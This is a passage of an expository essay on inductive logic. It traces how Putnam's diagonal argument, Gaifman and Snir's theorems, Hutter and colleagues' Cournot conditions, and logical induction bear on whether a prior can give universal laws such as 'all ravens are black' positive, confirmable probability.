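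Putnam set two conditions for an adequate inductive method. First, if a computable law is true, its instance confirmation must eventually rise above 1/2 and stay there, because scientists would eventually notice any computable pattern. Second, the method must itself be computable.

Carnap's c* fails the first condition. Suppose that exactly the primes are F and that someone has observed individuals 0 to 100, of which 25 are prime. The next individual, 101, is prime and therefore F, but c* does not depend on order and gives this a probability of (25 + 1)/(101 + 2), about 25 per cent. As primes become rarer, this probability falls towards zero.

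The prime number law was Putnam's example. He argued that existing scientific methods could establish it, so any reconstruction of those methods should be able to as well. Carnap replied that his published methods did not assume that individuals come in any order, and that "no physicist would seriously consider a law like Putnam's prime number law". He wanted to consider only laws of finite span, in which each outcome depends on a fixed number of outcomes just before it. Carnap may have been right about physicists, but c* also cannot learn the even-number law, which has finite span because each individual differs from the one before. As Sterkenburg notes, Carnap acknowledged elsewhere that inductive logic would eventually have to take order into account.

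Taking order into account helps with particular laws, but Putnam's argument applies to every computable method. Putnam builds a sequence one individual at a time. If the method gives a probability above 1/2 that individual 0 is F, then 0 is made not-F, and otherwise it is made F. The same rule is applied to each later individual, using the method's probability given the outcomes so far. The sequence is computable because the method is, yet the method never gives the next outcome a probability above 1/2.

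Putnam thought this counted against Carnap's approach in particular. The hypothetico-deductive method, which always predicts with the earliest proposed hypothesis that still fits the data, will settle on the true law if anyone ever proposes it. But Sterkenburg argues that this method has the same limitation as Carnap's, and this seems right. The hypothetico-deductive method makes no predictions until someone supplies the hypotheses. If an algorithm supplies them, a similar construction produces a computable law that is not among them.

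### From predictions to the law itself

Gaifman and Snir credited Putnam with the idea and proved a stronger result, their Theorem 3.8. They had to account for algorithms that only approximate a number, which may never establish whether the number is above 1/2 if it is exactly 1/2.

So they allowed a margin, which depends on a whole number k. At each step, calculate the probability that the next individual is F, given the sequence so far, with an error of at most 1/(2k). If the result is no more than 1/2 + 1/(2k), let the individual be F. The true probability of this outcome is then at most 1/2 + 1/k. If the result is higher, the true probability of F is above 1/2, so let the individual be not-F, which has a probability below 1/2. Whichever outcome the construction selects, its probability is at most 1/2 + 1/k, so the probability that the first m individuals all follow the sequence is at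 most

(1/2 + 1/k)ᵐ

With k = 10 this is 0.6ᵐ, which is about 1 in 27,000 for twenty individuals and less than 1 in 10²² for a hundred. By the Gaifman condition, the law that the whole sequence follows the construction has probability zero. (If the prior gives probability zero to some finite part of the sequence, the law already has probability zero.) The law is computable and true in one world, so the prior is dogmatic. Even after a million conforming cases, the probability that the next one conforms is still at most 0.6.

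For c*, the calculation is easy to do by hand and needs no margin, because the probabilities are simple fractions. The first individual is F with probability 1/2, so the construction makes it F. The next is F with probability 2/3, so the construction makes it not-F. With one of each, the probability is 1/2 again, and the next individual becomes F. The alternation continues forever, so the construction produces the even-number law, to which c* gives probability zero. Under c*, the first twenty individuals obey this law with probability 1 in 3,879,876.

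A new prior that puts half its weight on the even-number law and half on c* gives that law positive probability, but it still gives another law probability zero. The first individual is now F with probability 3/4, so the construction makes it not-F. This refutes the even-number law and leaves only c*, under which the construction continues with F, F, not-F, F, not-F and so on. The result is the even-number sequence with its first two members swapped, and the new prior gives it probability zero. If this law were added to the mixture as well, the resulting prior would give yet another law probability zero.

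### How many laws a prior can cover

No computable prior gives positive probability to every computable law, but if an algorithm can list a family of computable laws, some computable prior gives all of them positive probability (Corollary 3.11). One can give the laws on the list weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, much as Wrinch and Jeffreys did with rival laws. The weights shrink so quickly that finitely many terms are enough to compute the prior to any desired accuracy.

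Under such a prior, a law's probability can rise quickly. For example, a prior could put 1 per cent of its weight on "exactly the primes are F" and 99 per cent on c*. Under c*, the pattern that fits this law for individuals 0 to 9, with only 2, 3, 5 and 7 being F, has a probability of 1/2310. If that pattern appears, the law's probability rises from 1 per cent to about 96 per cent.

A prior that covers all the computable laws at once has to be more complex. Corollary 3.10 provides one that is computable only in the limit, meaning that an algorithm produces estimates that converge on each probability, but there is no way to tell how close the current estimate is. This prior gives positive probability to every consistent purely universal sentence, which means "for all numbers" followed by a condition that takes only finitely many steps to check. The extra complexity comes from having to know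 which of these sentences are consistent. A finite search will reveal any inconsistent sentence, but no algorithm can prove consistency in every remaining case. Without a known rate of convergence, "a miss here is as good as a mile", according to Mercier and colleagues, who consider this kind of limit useless in practice.

Corollary 3.10 also requires that the language have no empirical function symbols, such as f(n) for the number of particles a detector counts in hour n. With such a symbol, finite checks are no longer enough, because any finite number of the sentences "f(0) is not 0", "f(0) is not 1" and so on are consistent, but they cannot all be true.

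Even much more complex priors give some consistent sentence probability zero. Theorem 3.7 uses the sentence "F holds of exactly the numbers that encode true sentences of arithmetic", which Gaifman and Snir expressed as a finite list of conditions. For instance, F must hold of the code of "A and B" exactly when it holds of the codes of A and of B. The sentence is consistent because it is true in one world. Suppose a prior gives it positive probability, and some formula of arithmetic, however complicated, defines the prior's values on quantifier-free sentences. Then for any arithmetical sentence A, the probability that F satisfies the conditions and holds of A's code is positive if A is true and zero if A is false. This would define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out. So every arithmetically definable prior gives this sentence probability zero.

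That matters less for science than Theorem 3.8 does, because it is hard to imagine an experiment that would test whether some natural property coincides with arithmetical truth. The laws in Theorem 3.8 can be as ordinary as two outcomes alternating.

### Less dogmatism, more complexity

Gaifman and Snir concluded that "nondogmatism is bought at the price of higher complexity". Any definable prior can be improved without raising its level of complexity by mixing in a law to which it gives probability zero, as with c* above. But a prior that is at least as open-minded as every computable prior must be more complex than all of them, and Gaifman and Snir proved that one exists at the next level. According to Mercier and colleagues, Gaifman credited Putnam with first identifying this trade-off.

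One illustration is the mixture of all computable priors that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 as one of several models of prediction. Sterkenburg explains in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that if any computable probability measure generates the data, the mixture's predictions converge to the correct probabilities with probability 1. By Putnam's argument, the mixture itself cannot be computable.

Gaifman and Snir expected the trade-off to be more interesting among the computable priors themselves. They asked whether there is a primitive recursive prior that gives positive probability to "f(n) = g(n) for all n" for every primitive recursive function g. A function is primitive recursive if a program can calculate it using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before each loop starts. There seems to be no published answer, but a small change to the diagonal argument appears to show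 that no such prior exists.

The original construction uses conditional probabilities, which requires dividing by the probability of the sequence so far. The smaller that probability is, the more accurate the calculation has to be, and a primitive recursive program cannot run an unbounded search for enough accuracy. But it can compare unconditional probabilities instead. At step m, the program calculates the probability that f takes all the values chosen so far and then 0, and the probability that it takes them and then 1, each with an error of at most 1/4ᵐ. It then chooses the value with the lower result. The probability of the chosen sequence is now at most half of what it was before, plus 1/4ᵐ, so after m steps it is less than 2/2ᵐ, which goes to zero. Because the required accuracy is known in advance, the function g constructed this way is primitive recursive whenever the prior is, and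 the prior gives probability zero to the law that f always agrees with g.

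## Hutter and colleagues, 2013, and logical induction, 2016: priors that leave laws a chance

Suppose someone who knows nothing about ravens numbers them and gives each one probability 1/2 of being black, whatever colours the earlier ravens had. Carnap rejected this measure because it ignores experience. It also gives "all ravens are black" probability 0. As Hutter, Ng and colleagues pointed out in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), this person is therefore certain that some raven is not black, and no number of black ravens changes that.

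In a 2013 journal paper, Hutter and colleagues sought a prior for artificial agents that reason from uncertain knowledge. They concluded that its designer must include quantified sentences from the start, even if the agent only needs to predict the next raven. Strictly speaking, suitable probabilities for individual ravens are enough, such as those from Jeffreys's prior. But nobody would choose them without the law in mind, and Hutter and colleagues knew of no simple rule for choosing such probabilities that works for all laws at once.

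### The Cournot conditions

The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot held in 1843 that an event of probability zero is physically impossible if someone singles it out in advance. Hutter and colleagues turned this into a requirement that anything possible have a positive probability. How strict this requirement is depends on what counts as possible.

The strong Cournot condition requires a prior to give positive probability to every satisfiable sentence, meaning every sentence that is true in at least one world. Such a world is called a model of the sentence. It can contain any objects, whereas the numbers in Gaifman and Snir's worlds were always just 0, 1, 2 and so on.

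The plain Cournot condition covers only sentences that have a separating model. Hutter and colleagues used higher-order logic, which can quantify over functions as well as individuals and treats a property as a function whose values are "true" and "false". In a separating model, any two different functions that the language can name differ for some argument that it can also name. For example, if something is not black, then the property of being black differs from the trivial property that everything has, so in a separating model some named thing is not black. Any law that fails in such a model therefore has an exception that the language can name.

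### What it takes to confirm every law

A law needs more than a positive prior to become nearly certain. As with Gaifman and Snir's computable laws, the posterior after n favourable cases is the prior divided by the probability of the first n instances. If the prior is 0.1 and that probability never falls below 0.2, the posterior never exceeds 1/2. So the law's posterior approaches 1 as favourable cases accumulate exactly when its prior is positive and, as the Gaifman condition requires, equals the limit of the probabilities of its finite conjunctions.

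Theorem 27 extends this to all laws at once. A prior can confirm every universal hypothesis that has a separating model if and only if it satisfies both the Gaifman condition and the plain Cournot condition. The calculation above shows that these conditions are sufficient.

The Cournot condition is necessary because any sentence A is equivalent to the universal sentence "for every x, A and x = x". A prior that can confirm every universal sentence with a separating model must therefore give positive probability to every sentence with a separating model.

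The Gaifman condition is also necessary. For laws that have a separating model, this follows from the calculation. Suppose a law "for every x, φ(x)" has none. Then it is false in every separating model, so each of these models has a named exception to it. Let t be the exception in one of them, let E be the sentence "t is an exception", and consider the weaker law "for every x, φ(x) or E". The weaker law is true in that model, so the Gaifman condition holds for it. Its probability is P(law) + P(E), since the original law and E exclude each other. Once t is among the instances, the weaker law's finite conjunctions have probability P(the instances of φ) + P(E) for the same reason. Subtracting P(E) from both shows that the Gaifman condition holds for the original law too.

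Both conditions are therefore necessary for all these laws to be learnable. The theorem concerns only the limit and gives no estimate of how much evidence a law needs.

### Building such a prior

Theorem 40 shows that a prior can satisfy both conditions if the language has only countably many symbols. To construct one, we list all the sentences that have a separating model. For the i-th sentence, we choose one separating model in which it is true and give that model the weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1. The probability of any sentence is the total weight of the chosen models in which it is true.

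The i-th sentence has probability at least 1/(i(i + 1)), so the Cournot condition holds. The Gaifman condition holds because every chosen model is separating. If a law is false in one of these models, some named instance is also false in it, and the growing conjunction of instances eventually excludes that model.

Suppose that "all ravens are black" is third on the list, so that its prior is at least 1/12. The weights from the hundredth model onwards add up to 1/100. Among the first 99 models, each one in which the law is false contains a non-black raven with some number, so a long enough run of black ravens excludes them all. At most 1/100 of the original weight then remains against the law, and its posterior is at least

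(1/12) / (1/12 + 1/100)

which is about 89 per cent. Once the run has excluded every such model among the first 999, the posterior is at least about 99 per cent.

The run may have to be very long. If the billionth raven is the first non-black one in the first model on the list, that model keeps its weight of 1/2 until someone observes that raven, and the law's probability cannot rise above 1/2 before then. The order of the list and the choice of models are as arbitrary as α was in Hintikka's system, and they affect the results just as much.

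### Exceptions without names

The strong Cournot condition can conflict with the Gaifman condition, although it seems the more open-minded requirement. Hutter and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with non-standard numbers. A world could contain 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus a separate chain of objects with no beginning or end. The language has a name for 0 and a symbol for "the successor of", so its names cover every ordinary number but nothing in the extra chain. If everything is B except one object in that chain, every named instance of "everything is B" is true, yet the law is false.

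The single sentence "0 is B, the successor of anything that is B is also B, and something is not B" forces this situation. It violates mathematical induction, but it is still satisfiable because mathematical induction is an axiom about numbers, not a truth of pure logic. Under the strong Cournot condition, its probability must therefore be positive. But for every n, the sentence entails that 0, 1, 2, ..., n are all B and that something else is not. Under the Gaifman condition, the probability of this combination shrinks to zero as n grows, so the sentence must have probability zero. The plain Cournot condition avoids the conflict because the sentence has no separating model.

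It seems reasonable to ignore exceptions that nobody could point to. But whether an exception has a name depends on the language. If the only name is "a", then "a is black and something else is not" describes an ordinary possibility, but the sentence has no separating model, so the Gaifman condition gives it probability zero. The language therefore needs a name for everything that might turn up. Numbering the ravens provides these names.

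Extra names can also prevent confirmation. Hutter and colleagues excluded from their logic an operator that forms descriptions such as "the one thing that is not B", because it would name non-standard numbers. Observing 0, 1, 2 and so on would then not cover all the named instances, and even an endless run of favourable cases might not confirm the law.

### No algorithm can approximate it

The construction requires a list of the sentences that have separating models, and no algorithm can produce that list. Hutter and colleagues left finding reasonable approximations as the main challenge for future work.

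No algorithm can even produce estimates that converge on the right values for the prior as a whole. Higher-order logic can state the axioms of arithmetic in a single sentence. By the Gaifman condition, conditioning the prior on that sentence gives every true statement of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. By Tarski's theorem, no algorithm's estimates can converge on these values. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, credit Sawin and Demski with a general proof from 2013 that no computable approximation exists for any non-dogmatic probability that satisfies the Gaifman condition and a weak form of logical consistency.

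One can therefore keep the Gaifman condition or have a computable approximation, but not both. Garrabrant and colleagues chose the approximation. Demski had taken a step in this direction in 2012, with an algorithm whose probabilities become logically consistent in the limit. As far as Garrabrant and colleagues knew, Demski was also the first to formally state the further requirement that a consistent theory with infinitely many axioms should have positive probability as a whole.

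### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues studied uncertainty about mathematics, for example about what a long computation will output. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because it gives every theorem probability 1 even if no one has proved it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one answer to this problem.

The method works like a stock market. Each day an algorithm sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and a share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true. Meanwhile a slow process proves theorems. By day n, for example, it might have found every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the natural numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. Traders buy and sell at these prices, using strategies a computer can work out in polynomial time, meaning that the running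 time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

A trader exploits the market if the trader's possible losses stay within a fixed bound while the possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss counts as possible on a given day if it would result from a combination of truth values that the theorems found so far have not excluded. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader exploits them, and Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that produces such prices.

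The price of each sentence converges, because if it kept swinging between 40 and 50 cents forever, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying low and selling high. The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every provable sentence and 0 for every refutable one.

The algorithm revises its prices, so a zero need not be permanent, unlike in Carnap's system. Someone could set every price to 0 on day 23 and the sequence would still be a logical inductor, so the theory guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

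### Positive probabilities for laws

One can state a law about ravens by adding a predicate B to the language of arithmetic, with "n is B" meaning that raven n is black. The axioms do not determine which numbers are B, so they neither prove nor refute "everything is B". According to the non-dogmatism theorem, the limiting probability of any such sentence lies strictly between 0 and 1.

In the proof, a trader with one dollar spends 50 cents on a share in the law when the price falls below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it falls below 1/4, and so on. If the price approached zero, the trader would buy infinitely many shares for a total of one dollar. Since no theorem refutes the law, each share might still pay a dollar, so the possible gains would be unlimited. No such trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the price cannot approach zero.

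A second theorem, the Occam bound, relates a sentence's limiting probability to its simplicity. If the axioms do not refute a sentence, its limiting probability is at least C/2ᵏ, where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a positive constant that is the same for all sentences. This resembles Wrinch and Jeffreys's proposal to favour simpler laws, with program length in place of the number of parameters. But the bound is only a minimum, so a simple law need not be probable. The minimum is about a million times lower for a law whose program is 20 bits longer.

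Uniform non-dogmatism applies to any infinite list of sentences that an algorithm can generate and that are jointly consistent with the axioms. It means that the probability that the first n are all true stays above some fixed positive number, however large n is. The usual axioms of set theory form such a list. If each had an independent probability of 1/2, the whole theory would have probability zero, by the same multiplication as in Popper's proof. The predictions of a computable law, such as "exactly the primes are B", form another such list.

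Gaifman and Snir's diagonal argument does not apply here, because the limiting probabilities are approximable but not computable. The diagonal construction chooses outcomes with probabilities not much above 1/2, which requires knowing roughly how probable each outcome is. But on day n an algorithm can look up only that day's price and cannot compute how far that price is from its limit.

Suppose the algorithm still picks whichever colour for raven n has the lower price that day, given the colours chosen so far. The resulting sequence is computable, so by uniform non-dogmatism the probabilities of its finite parts stay above some positive number. The prices must therefore change later. In the limit, the chosen colours eventually have probabilities close to 1, given the earlier ones, although none was priced as likely on the day the algorithm chose it. Applying the construction to the limiting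 probabilities would produce a sequence whose probability falls to zero, but no algorithm could calculate that sequence, so it would not be a computable law.

Gaifman and Snir's own limit-computable prior avoids the argument in the same way. But it satisfies the Gaifman condition, so an algorithm can approximate it for quantifier-free sentences but not for all sentences. A logical inductor's prices, by contrast, converge for every sentence in the language.

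### What is lost without the Gaifman condition

The limiting probabilities violate the Gaifman condition for the consistency of Peano arithmetic, which can be stated as a universal law: "for every x, x does not encode a proof of a contradiction from the axioms". Assume the axioms are consistent. For each particular number, a finite check proves the corresponding instance, so every instance and every finite conjunction of instances has a limiting probability of 1. Under the Gaifman condition, the law would also have probability 1. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the axioms do not prove their own consistency, and by the non-dogmatism theorem, an unprovable sentence has a limiting probability below 1.

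Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of the same kind, a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2 although the axioms do not prove this in general. On day n, the price of "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2" gets close to 1 as n grows, even if running the program for that n would take far longer than n days. The price of the general statement stays below 1. As in Carnap's systems, the next instance is almost certain and the law is not, but here the law has a positive probability.

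The same limitation applies to ravens. The infinite theory "0 is B, 1 is B, 2 is B, ..., but not everything is B" is consistent with the axioms, because any finite part of it is true if the only exception is a large enough number. By uniform non-dogmatism, the probability that the first n ravens are black but not all ravens are therefore stays above some fixed positive number, however large n is. Suppose that this probability falls towards 0.02 as n grows, and that the law has a prior of 0.10. As black ravens accumulate, the law's posterior then rises towards 0.10/0.12, or about 83 per cent, but never exceeds it.

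The remaining 17 per cent is the probability of an exception among the non-standard numbers, where nobody could observe it. The probability that the next raven is black still goes to 1, and so does the probability that the next million all are. So the missing 17 per cent hardly matters for predicting ravens. It matters more in mathematics, where a statement such as the consistency of arithmetic is interesting in itself, although someone who thinks certainty requires a proof may not see a probability below 1 as a defect.
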